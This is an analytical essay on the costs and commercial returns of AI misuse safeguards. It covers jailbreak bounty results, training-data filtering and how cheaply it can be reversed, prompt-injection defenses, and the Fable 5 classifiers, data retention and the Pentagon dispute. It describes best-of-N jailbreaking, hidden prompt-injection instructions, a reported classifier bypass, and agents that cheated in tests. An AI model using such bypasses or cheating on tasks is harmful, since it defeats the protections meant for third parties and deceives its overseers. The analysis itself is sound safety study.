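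Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious vulnerability, meaning a jailbreak that got at least half the detail of an unprotected model on more than five of the eight forbidden questions. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the rebuilt 2025 design, they would have found three or four serious vulnerabilities on average. They would still have had a more than one in ten chance of finding only one by luck, so the evidence for better protection is weaker than the evidence for lower cost. Experts outside the bounty program had also found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

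The invented company described earlier spends $40 million a year on running its model, receives 500 million harmless requests and loses $1 per wrongful block. At the rates Anthropic reported in 2025, the classifiers would cost it $9.5 million in compute and $1.9 million in false positives. At the newer rates, they would cost $0.4 million and $0.25 million. If the company's other figures stayed the same, its annual loss of $5.9 million would become a profit of about $4.9 million.

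That profit depends on the $9 million a year the company got from screening, mostly through contracts with buyers who insisted on it. Few buyers would insist on a filter for chemical weapons. With no returns, the company would lose about $4 million a year even with the cheaper classifiers, mainly on engineers and a delayed launch. A shadow deployment also can't measure how many customers leave, so the commercial test came only when strict classifiers shipped with flagship models later in 2026.

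### Removing dangerous material from training data

A safeguard classifier works only while the developer is running the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters (weights) are public, can run it without the classifier. Developers of these models can try to keep them from learning dangerous knowledge at all.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They first searched each document for terms from a blocklist. More than 90% of documents passed, and a small classifier could then check those the search had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. In their strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted every flagged document, which removed 8–9% of the total.

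The researchers also trained a model on the unfiltered data, which allows a rare comparison with the same model built without the safety work. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on subjects other than biology, but knew much less about biological threats. Their knowledge of these threats stayed low through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the researchers had removed. Such training had typically undone earlier defenses within a few hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the prompt.

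A developer pays for data filtering once but pays to run a classifier on every request. However, filtering is cheap to undo, at least for someone with the right data and skills. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for about $50 of computing time. They also removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences, and found that restoring the lost ability cost about $80 even for the largest model.

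Newer methods make safeguards more expensive to reverse. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, actively suppressed medical knowledge during training, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A model with 1 billion parameters needed over 20 times as much medical text to relearn that knowledge as it did after filtering alone. If the same multiple applied to the *Deep Ignorance* models, reversing the safeguard would still cost only about $1,000. That might stop a casual user but not a criminal group. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) nevertheless ranks filtering among the most durable defenses for open weights, which mainly indicates how weak the alternatives are.

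In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot filtered material related to cyberattacks out of the training text and reinforcement learning tasks for a commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while trying to keep the model's general coding skills. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company didn't want its open weights to advance the state of the art in hacking.

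*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of tasks, the released version of K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and a version trained without filtering solved 90.5%. Filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the new model's improvement. One reason may be that finding flaws in software takes much of the same knowledge as writing it. Removing all of that knowledge would ruin a product that Moonshot sells largely on its coding ability.

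The model remained competitive at coding, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Without a coding score for the unfiltered version, the commercial cost of the filtering is hard to estimate. Security firms that want to test their own systems might prefer a rival such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on Moonshot's hacking test.

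Moonshot may also have been thinking of regulators. A week before the release, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities. If a hacking score could affect whether a company may distribute its model abroad, lowering that score could be worth more to the company than the customers it loses by doing so. Moonshot had probably begun the filtering before the proposal appeared, but it might have expected one like it.

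A developer that keeps its weights private can recover some of the lost sales. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests offering the public a filtered model and giving trusted users access to a fully capable one. O'Brien and colleagues propose a cheaper variant, in which everyone uses the filtered model but trusted users can connect it to a database of the missing knowledge. A vaccine company might pay extra for either, and the developer would then be selling the knowledge it had removed for safety.

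### Protecting the buyer and protecting strangers

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides hostile instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent may follow them as though they came from its user. If a company's agent sends confidential files to a stranger as a result, the company suffers most of the damage, so it has an obvious reason to pay for protection. In misuse, by contrast, the user gives the harmful instructions, and the safeguard protects people who aren't party to the sale.

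Cloud companies market defenses against prompt injection as protection for the buyer. In a guide for executives, Google Cloud presents its screening service, Model Armor, as a way to stop chatbots from leaking personal data or giving off-brand answers, and to keep office assistants from exposing confidential projects. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* page lists the service at $0.10 per million tokens after the first 2 million each month. A company whose agents read a billion tokens a month would pay about $100 a month. Leaving aside false positives, the service would pay for itself if it prevented one $120,000 data leak in a century.

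Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a similar service, Bedrock Guardrails. In December 2024 it cut the price of the content filters by 80%, to $0.15 per 1,000 text units, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024). A text unit is up to 1,000 characters, so the new price was roughly $0.60 per million tokens. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* page for its European sovereign cloud now lists about €0.26 per 1,000 units. We can infer from these prices that two large companies expect customers to buy screening, but not how many do or whether selling it is profitable. The 80% cut could reflect cheaper classifiers, strong competition or disappointing sales.

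The buyer also controls how strict these filters are. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, customers choose how confident the filter must be before it reports a problem, and can set this separately for different kinds of content. Leaving this choice to the buyer works fairly well for prompt injection, although a leak can also hurt people whose data the buyer holds. For misuse, a buyer would set the filter too loosely, for the same reason as the company in the earlier threshold example.

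Some businesses do have a reason to pay for jailbreak detection. An airline with a public chatbot doesn't want a prankster to make it insult passengers and post the result. Here a jailbreak defense protects the airline, which pays for it, from one of the chatbot's users. One of Amazon's newer screening tools returns separate scores for jailbreaks and prompt injection, according to Classmethod, an IT company that tested it. An airline could act on both scores, while a company whose only users are its own employees might ignore the jailbreak score. Neither would gain much from a filter for questions about nerve agents, because people rarely ask an airline's chatbot about them.

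Anthropic's weapons classifiers are built into its service, and ordinary customers cannot loosen them. Anthropic developed them to meet its self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy, which lets it release a model that could substantially help novices make such weapons only if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In theory, the classifiers are very valuable, because without them Anthropic would have to forgo all the revenue from its most capable models. That return would disappear if Anthropic relaxed the policy, whereas an airline has reasons to protect its chatbot regardless of its supplier's rules.

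Other developers have released capable models with much weaker protection. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 even though, according to TechInformed, British and American government testers found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

Misuse classifiers may also protect a developer from being copied. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was much worse at hacking than its general ability would suggest. It failed all 41 tasks in one test of attacks on Google's Chrome browser, while the strongest hacking models in the comparison solved an average of 20. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. If this is true, The Decoder suggests, Anthropic's classifiers may have kept advanced hacking out of the outputs that Moonshot collected. That would have given Anthropic a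 competitive advantage from a safeguard meant to protect third parties. But the advantage would have been brief, since Moonshot's next model solved 90.5% of the tasks on the company's own hacking test before Moonshot removed anything.

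## What happened when strict safeguards shipped with flagship models in 2026?

In June 2026 Anthropic released its most capable model to the public, with its strictest misuse filters yet. If the alternative was to keep the model off the market, the filters probably earned far more than they cost. But they made the model almost useless for biology research, and Anthropic's policy of storing customers' conversations put off many businesses, especially in regulated industries such as banking. Anthropic spent the next few months loosening both the filters and the storage policy.

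### One model, two levels of protection

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of cyberdefenders and companies that maintain critical software. It considered the model too risky to release more widely, but hoped to offer the public a similar one once its safeguards were strong enough. On June 9 it launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners. They are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

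Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers (distillation). When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic argued in its launch announcement that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than a refusal.

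A fallback also makes it cheaper to be strict. In the earlier threshold example, a company that bore all the damage from harmful answers would block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If customers mind a fallback only a tenth as much as a refusal, and the weaker model's answers do no harm, the most profitable threshold falls to about 0.1%.

Anthropic set the filters so strictly that they blocked many requests the company knew were probably harmless, including almost all questions about biology. Labor costs also rose. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the problem by moving staff from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

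Anthropic launched with such crude filters because waiting for more precise ones would have delayed general release by weeks or months, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). This makes commercial sense even if the filters lose a lot of sales. If the model would add $100 million a month in profit without filters, and crude filters lose a fifth of this, launching two months early brings in $160 million that the company would otherwise have missed. Waiting is better only if early frustration with the filters drives away customers who would later have been worth more than $160 million.

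### Five percent of sessions

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average could hide a higher rate in long sessions, since a session can be a chat with a handful of requests or an agent's job with hundreds. Heloir Yan (2026), in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, pointed out that Anthropic was promoting Fable 5 for long jobs, which give a classifier the most chances to intervene.

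As a simple model, suppose that 5% of ten-request chats contain a flagged request, and that every request has the same independent chance of being flagged. The chance of at least one flag in a session of n requests is then

1 − 0.95^(n/10)

For a job with 100 requests this is 40%, and for one with 500 it is 92%. But real requests aren't independent. An agent reformatting invoices may never encounter a forbidden topic, while one repairing a login system may encounter them constantly. The risk for most long jobs is probably lower than the formula gives, and for a few it is much higher.

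The session rate can also make the safeguards look more intrusive than they are. A session counts as having a fallback even if Opus handles only one of its 500 requests and Fable 5 handles the rest.

How much harm a flag does depends on how the customer reaches the model. Companies that build their own software on Claude use its programming interface (API), which refuses flagged requests by default. Heloir Yan noted that the refusal arrives marked as a successful response, so a program that checks only for errors may carry on as if the step had worked. Developers can turn on automatic fallback, and Anthropic doesn't charge for requests it refuses before producing any output. These customers therefore mainly lose the engineering time they spend on handling refusals, plus any jobs that go wrong before that handling is in place.

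### What independent testers found

Testing companies had to decide whether to credit Fable 5 with answers from its fallback model, Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes their different approaches. Artificial Analysis counted the fallback answers as Fable 5's. Fallbacks occurred on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and Fable 5 still came first in the company's overall index. Vals AI, which saw Fable 5 refuse nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, published two sets of scores.

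| Vals AI test | Opus 4.8 answers blocked questions | Blocked questions count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond when the scoring changed. If it was about as accurate on the questions it answered as the combined system was overall, the filters blocked roughly 40% of the test. A student using the Claude app would hardly notice, because Opus 4.8 evidently gets most of these questions right, but a company that hadn't turned on fallback would have noticed immediately. The overall index barely moved, so the filters hurt some customers much more than others.

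Falling back to Opus hurt performance more on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended work by AI agents, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks Opus took over. The tasks Opus took over don't seem to have been harder in general, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% on the tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 24.0% on the whole test.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September 1 announcement of an updated model, contains something close to the missing comparison between a product and the same product without its safety work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on. Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 60.9%. Unless the gap is noise, the extra safeguards lowered the score by about a twelfth. The original Fable 5 scored 42.0%, so a few months of ordinary progress raised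 the score by more than twice as much as removing the extra safeguards did.

The safeguards hurt professional biologists the most. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 beat specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. Anthropic cited this result as a reason for caution, because the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The filters therefore removed the model from a market where it was unusually valuable. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus, and biologists had little reason to pay extra when Opus would answer most of their questions anyway.

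### Eighteen days off the market

Fable 5 had been available for three days when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

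The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic first said that the model had found a few minor, already known software flaws. On June 30, it added that the model had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported that every model it tested could write the same code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and that several less capable models could find the same flaws. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new.

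The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, which interrupted programmers doing routine work.

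Strong safeguards evidently don't guarantee permission to sell a model. Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government before launch and still lost 18 days of sales. But if one narrow bypass was enough for the government to intervene, Anthropic probably couldn't have sold the same model with no safeguards at all. The safeguards can be credited with Fable 5's revenue only if releasing it without them was not an option. Until June, the main reason to rule out such a release was Anthropic's own policy.

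The government didn't restrict GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could do the same things, so officials may have reacted partly to Anthropic's own warnings about how dangerous its new models were. If so, a company that had said less about the dangers might have kept selling its models.

### Thirty days of stored conversations

A classifier that examines one exchange at a time can miss an attack spread over many. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each version has a 1% chance of working, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 succeeds. A single strange request is weak evidence of an attack, so the developer needs a record of past requests to see the obvious pattern across all 300.

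Other attacks span multiple accounts or sessions. In September 2026, Anthropic described an operation against about 50 organizations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

Anthropic therefore decided to store all prompts and answers from Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days. It promised not to train models on them, and it let a small group of approved employees read conversations only if its systems flagged potential serious harm or the customer asked. The rule did not affect ordinary consumers, whose conversations the company already stored. *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that it did affect organizations with zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic kept nothing.

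Some of these organizations couldn't easily accept the change. Many operate under strict rules about who may see privileged legal documents, inside financial information or reports on drug safety. A company that lets a new supplier hold its data may also have to notify all its customers and rewrite their contracts, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). These requirements apply even if the supplier promises not to misuse the data.

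Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 as a result, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, another DeepLearning.AI article. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, also declined because it didn't want to hand over its secret test questions. In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and that it might lose business unless competitors adopted a similar one. OpenAI then promised approved business customers zero retention on its most capable models, which gave those who objected to Anthropic's rule an alternative.

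*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also discusses Fable's retention issues in the prospectus it filed in October for its stock market listing. A company has legal reasons to tell investors about anything that might hurt sales, so the disclosure shows that Anthropic took the problem seriously, but not how much business it lost.

By then Anthropic was already relaxing its data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributed the change to pushback from enterprises. On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers, and let eligible organizations use Fable with zero data retention until the system was ready. A public beta followed in November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic,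 2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

The system still needs a record of past conversations, but the customer stores it in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated monitors scan the record for signs of misuse. If they find any, they send the customer's security team an alert that contains no prompts or answers, and the team investigates. Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations. Anthropic charges nothing for the service, though customers pay their cloud provider for storage. For everyone else, Anthropic still stores conversations for thirty days by default, according to its *Covered Models*.

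This turns a safeguard that mainly protected third parties into something closer to a security product for the buyer. The monitors can detect stolen logins and agents that break into systems their users never meant them to touch, and a bank would want to know about both. The change may also have weakened the protection for third parties, because alerting the customer's own security team works badly when the customer is planning the attack. Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers on all traffic, which limits this risk for attacks that a single exchange would reveal.

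Companies including Snowflake and Stripe praised the new system in Anthropic's announcement, and one consulting customer said it could now use AI in sensitive parts of its business. But these customers were comparing the system with the June rule. Compared with a product that has no monitoring, the system mostly recovers sales that the safety work had lost. It adds new revenue only if some buyers choose Claude because of the monitoring.

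### Loosening the filters

Anthropic improved the biology filter first. It rewrote the list of permitted and forbidden content in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. On August 7 it announced that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its own tests. Users could now ask about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork without losing access to the better model, and doctors got more help with clinical questions. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, which had by then replaced Opus 4.8 for biology.

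Three weeks later, Anthropic described the same 85% differently, as a fall in flags on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both descriptions can be right only if research questions, which the filter still blocks, made up a very small share of the fallbacks in the August tests. That might be because few biologists use Claude, or because biologists had already stopped trying to use Fable 5 for their work.

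The September announcement also promised that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, would see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filters. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that let people use Fable to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Suppose the old filters intervened 100 times, 30 of them on requests to find vulnerabilities, and the new filters intervened 40 times. Greater accuracy would then explain only the drop from 70 to 40 on the other requests, a 43% reduction.

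Anthropic measured the 60% reduction against the previous filters on Fable 5, which were presumably the ones it had tightened in July to satisfy the government. Some of the reduction may therefore only reverse the extra interruptions that programmers had faced since then. Anthropic did not publish the number of interventions per session before or after the change, so customers couldn't tell how often the new filters would still interrupt them.

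Anthropic set up programs that give vetted professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with looser filters. By September, the first life scientists had enrolled in a program it developed with the US government. At that point, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations. Researchers on data filtering had also suggested this kind of trusted access. It can recover lost sales, but only as fast as the developer can check applicants.

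### OpenAI's warning about Astra

OpenAI prepared its customers for stricter filters on the same day that Anthropic announced looser ones. It said that GPT-6 Astra had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and that it would soon release the model broadly but at first give only trusted testers its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse or unauthorized behavior, which could slow, pause or stop a user's task.

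Customers of the two companies faced similar problems. For a long agent job, a pause could be worse than a fallback, because work stops until someone notices. But a fallback, in which a weaker model does part of the work, may be harder to detect in the results. Neither company has published figures that would let a customer compare pauses with fallbacks.

Astra's safeguards may have reduced the amount of business Anthropic lost because of its own. A frustrated programmer has less reason to leave Claude if the best competing model also interrupts legitimate security work. But OpenAI did not match Anthropic's data retention rule, so customers who objected to that rule could avoid it by switching to OpenAI.

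### Which sales did the safeguards cost?

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz considered this disappointing by the company's standards and mentioned Fable's retention rule as one possible reason. But he pointed out that people had disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, that Astra was impressive, and that some observers blamed a seasonal dip in usage. The June suspension can't explain slow growth in the third quarter, because it ended on the last day of the second quarter. If anything, it made the growth look better by reducing second-quarter revenue.

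September's figures are just as hard to interpret. On a single day, Anthropic relaxed the retention rule, narrowed the cybersecurity filters and replaced Fable 5 with a much better model. It also cut the cost of a typical workload by about 25%, and of some agent work by up to 45%. Customers who came back that week could have done so because of any or all of these changes.

Limited computing capacity also makes the losses harder to estimate. At launch, Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks because it wasn't sure it could meet demand. When a company is short of computing power, a customer who leaves in frustration frees up capacity for another, so wrongful blocks cost the company less than they would if it had capacity to spare.

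Anthropic could learn more from its own records. The August biology update came without a new model or a price cut, so the company could compare spending before and after it by customers who had often triggered the biology filter, using customers who rarely had to account for other trends, much as Hausman did with nuclear plants. It could do a similar comparison for customer-held storage, which some organizations are getting months before others. Neither comparison would include the companies that read the rules in June and never signed up.

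## Do customers and investors reward a reputation for safety?

A developer can earn money from a reputation for safety even if its safety work is poor, and may earn nothing from good safety work that nobody knows about. Anthropic is better known for safety than OpenAI, yet OpenAI's best agents cheated less often than Anthropic's in Gray Swan's tests. Anthropic's reputation has probably attracted some customers, and it has certainly lost the company government business. But most of the evidence on what buyers want points to capability and price, and nobody seems to have measured how much they would pay for safety alone.

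### A warning in the prospectus

Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus for listing its shares, on October 26, 2026. In it, the company said that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract business customers, and that a perceived safety lapse could hurt its revenue disproportionately. It also warned that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*.

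If Anthropic is right, a reputation for safety increases both sales and the losses from a public failure. Suppose the reputation adds 3% to a company's annual revenue, but a public failure would cost the company 20% of a year's revenue, compared with 10% for a less trusted rival. The reputation is then worth having if the chance of such a failure is below about 30% a year. It also gives the company a stronger reason to prevent failures or to hide them from customers.

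But Anthropic's statements are legal warnings, and it gave no measurement to support them. US securities rules require a listed company to describe the risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Investors can sue over a risk that the company left out or misdescribed, but they have little reason to sue over a warning that never comes true, so lawyers tend to include everything. Anthropic's warnings fill about 94 of the document's roughly 300 pages and include the possible end of humanity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

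The share of large US companies in the S&P 500 that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reviews research on cybersecurity, where companies that warned of attacks were once more likely to suffer breaches later. This link weakened after regulators issued guidance in 2011, because companies began including the warning regardless of their exposure.

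Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies responsible. For half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not disclose it in its next filing. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. A prospectus is therefore a guide to what might hurt shareholders. We can infer from Anthropic's prospectus that the company and its lawyers thought it could plausibly lose money by losing its reputation, but we can't infer how much money the reputation brings in.

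### What business customers pay for

Surveys of large companies suggest that Anthropic has grown mostly because of better models. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) surveyed 100 senior executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Executives who used Anthropic's models for software development and data analysis consistently said they had adopted them because of rapid gains in capability. Three-quarters of Anthropic's customers were using its newest models at the time. If they had chosen the company mainly for its reputation, more of them would probably have settled for its cheaper, older models.

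Trust did matter to these executives. About 65% preferred to buy from established software suppliers when they could, citing trust, easier purchasing and integration with their existing systems. The executives also trusted AI developers more than they had two years earlier, but this was true of OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Those who explained their preference for closed models mentioned data security, which is separate from preventing people from using a model to build weapons.

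Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on business spending, says that "money follows capability". It estimates that Anthropic's share of business spending on model APIs rose from 40% to 55% in a year, while OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31% and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and Wang and colleagues work for a16z, an investor in OpenAI. Each firm might favor the company it invested in, but both conclude that customers buy for capability.

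These shares don't follow any obvious ranking by safety. OpenAI gained while dozens of families were suing it over ChatGPT, and Google lost more than half of its share without a comparable scandal in its business products. A simpler explanation is that programmers preferred Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Enterprise Technology Research, which surveys about 500 businesses, found that the share of them using Claude and planning to continue rose from 21% to 48% in the year to March 2026. It attributed much of the rise to coding assistants, according to SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now*.

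Price also matters to customers. In a Harris Poll of 600 chief information officers, 55% had already changed AI supplier at least once, mainly to reduce costs, according to Dataiku's *Best LLMs for business*. Dataiku sells software for managing several AI suppliers, so it benefits if switching seems common.

Payment records don't depend on the reasons people give for what they buy, which may be chosen to sound respectable. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, can see which AI companies its customers pay. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in this data for the first time in April 2026. The table gives October's figures from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). SpaceXAI makes Grok.

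| Company | Share of businesses paying | Change since September |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44.8% | +1.1 points |
| OpenAI | 40.6% | No change |
| SpaceXAI | 6.3% | +2.2 points |

SpaceXAI gained twice as many percentage points as Anthropic, from a much smaller base. This came less than a year after Grok publicly posted images that undressed women at users' request, and Grok 4.7 later cheated in about half of Gray Swan's runs. Kharazian reports that SpaceXAI is the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data and attributes its growth to a good coding product, a popular agent and plenty of computing power. Observers usually cite similar strengths to explain Anthropic's rise.

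Safety could still work as a minimum standard. A bank might reject any supplier that its risk department considers reckless, then choose the most capable of the rest. If the survey later asked for its main reason, the bank would say capability, and its answer would not show the effect of safety. SpaceXAI's growth shows that many businesses either have no such standard or think Grok meets it. But 6.3% is a small share, and Ramp's data can't show how many businesses considered Grok and rejected it.

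About 1% of the businesses in Ramp's data account for 80% of what the whole group pays OpenAI and Anthropic. These heavy users are mostly technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. A hospital or a school district might care much more about a supplier's reputation, but its preferences would barely affect these figures.

Anthropic's revenue was ahead of OpenAI's by the third quarter of 2026, at $16.8 billion against $10 billion (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *AI to ROI News & Analysis*). Anyone crediting safety for this lead would have to explain why it appeared only after Anthropic's coding tools took off, even though the company had been known for safety since its founding in 2021.

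### Whom consumers trust

Consumers who know several AI assistants tend to trust Anthropic's more. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% trusted Claude more, as did 66% of those who ranked both Claude and Google's Gemini. But only 7% of users had Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Gemini.

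The trust seems to come from using Claude rather than from hearing that Anthropic is careful. Among Claude's users, 76% placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but did not use it. ChatGPT's users trusted ChatGPT about as much as Claude's users trusted Claude. Among people who had heard of each assistant but did not use it, the figures were 54% for ChatGPT and 60% for Gemini, so Anthropic had a worse reputation among outsiders than its less safety-focused rivals. Zou concludes that people come to trust Claude by using it, though part of the gap may exist because people who already trusted it were more likely to try it.

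Zou also estimated what people would pay for particular features. Each participant made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, which differed in price, whether staff could read conversations, whether the company trained models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. The statistical model has the same form as the one OpenAI used to fit reward models, with a plan's appeal in place of an answer's score. If each extra dollar a month lowers a plan's appeal by *a*, and a feature raises it by *b*, the feature is worth *b*/*a* dollars a month. Participants placed the highest value, $11.20 a month, on keeping human reviewers out of their conversations.

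This is a problem for safety measures that rely on staff reading suspicious conversations, although people might object less to a review that happens only after a warning. The experiment did not include safety as a feature. Researchers could use the same method with business buyers by varying an agent's price, its success rate and how often it does something destructive. That would separate the effect of safety on buyers' choices from the effects of capability and price, which spending data can't do. It would still measure only what people say they would buy, and a purchasing manager may be more cautious in a hypothetical choice than when facing a real deadline.

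### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's reputation for safety lost it a customer in 2026 and may have won it others. The US military was using Claude under a contract worth up to $200 million when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted access in February. Anthropic refused to allow every lawful use, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), the label would end its federal contracts and bar companies that worked with the government from working with Anthropic. President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon applied the label.

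The $200 million is little more than 1% of Anthropic's current quarterly revenue. Losing customers who also work for the government could cost far more. If 10% of a company's revenue came from military contractors and a fifth of them left to protect their own contracts, the company would lose 2% of its revenue, or about $340 million in a quarter like Anthropic's third. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could cause significant reputational harm however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. It has not published how much business it has lost.

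Consumers reacted the other way. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store as OpenAI accepted its own deal with the Pentagon, and *Pathways to AGI* takes this as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its market may be better aligned than critics had assumed. But downloading an app is free, and some people may have wanted to annoy the government or punish OpenAI. In Zou's survey four months later, only 7% of users had made Claude their main assistant. Zou did not measure Claude's share before the dispute, so it might have been even lower without it.

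The dispute didn't visibly slow Anthropic's sales to businesses either. Anthropic overtook OpenAI among Ramp's customers two months later, and its revenue kept growing quickly. But Claude's share of businesses had been rising quickly for months before February, so this growth doesn't show that the refusal attracted any customers.

Courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In August, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain label. As of late October, Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, Nolan reports.

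Anthropic's limits protect people who are not parties to the sale, such as Americans whom the military might have monitored. The Pentagon wanted the limits removed, and a competitor was ready to take the work. A company that kept such limits purely for profit would have to expect other customers to make up the loss, and in February Anthropic could not have known that they would.

A political reputation can also cost less cautious companies money. According to Kharazian, investors marked down SpaceXAI after the Democrats' victories in the November elections because of Elon Musk's ties to the Trump administration. Kharazian found no evidence that business customers would leave. A change of government could also turn Anthropic's position with federal agencies into an advantage.

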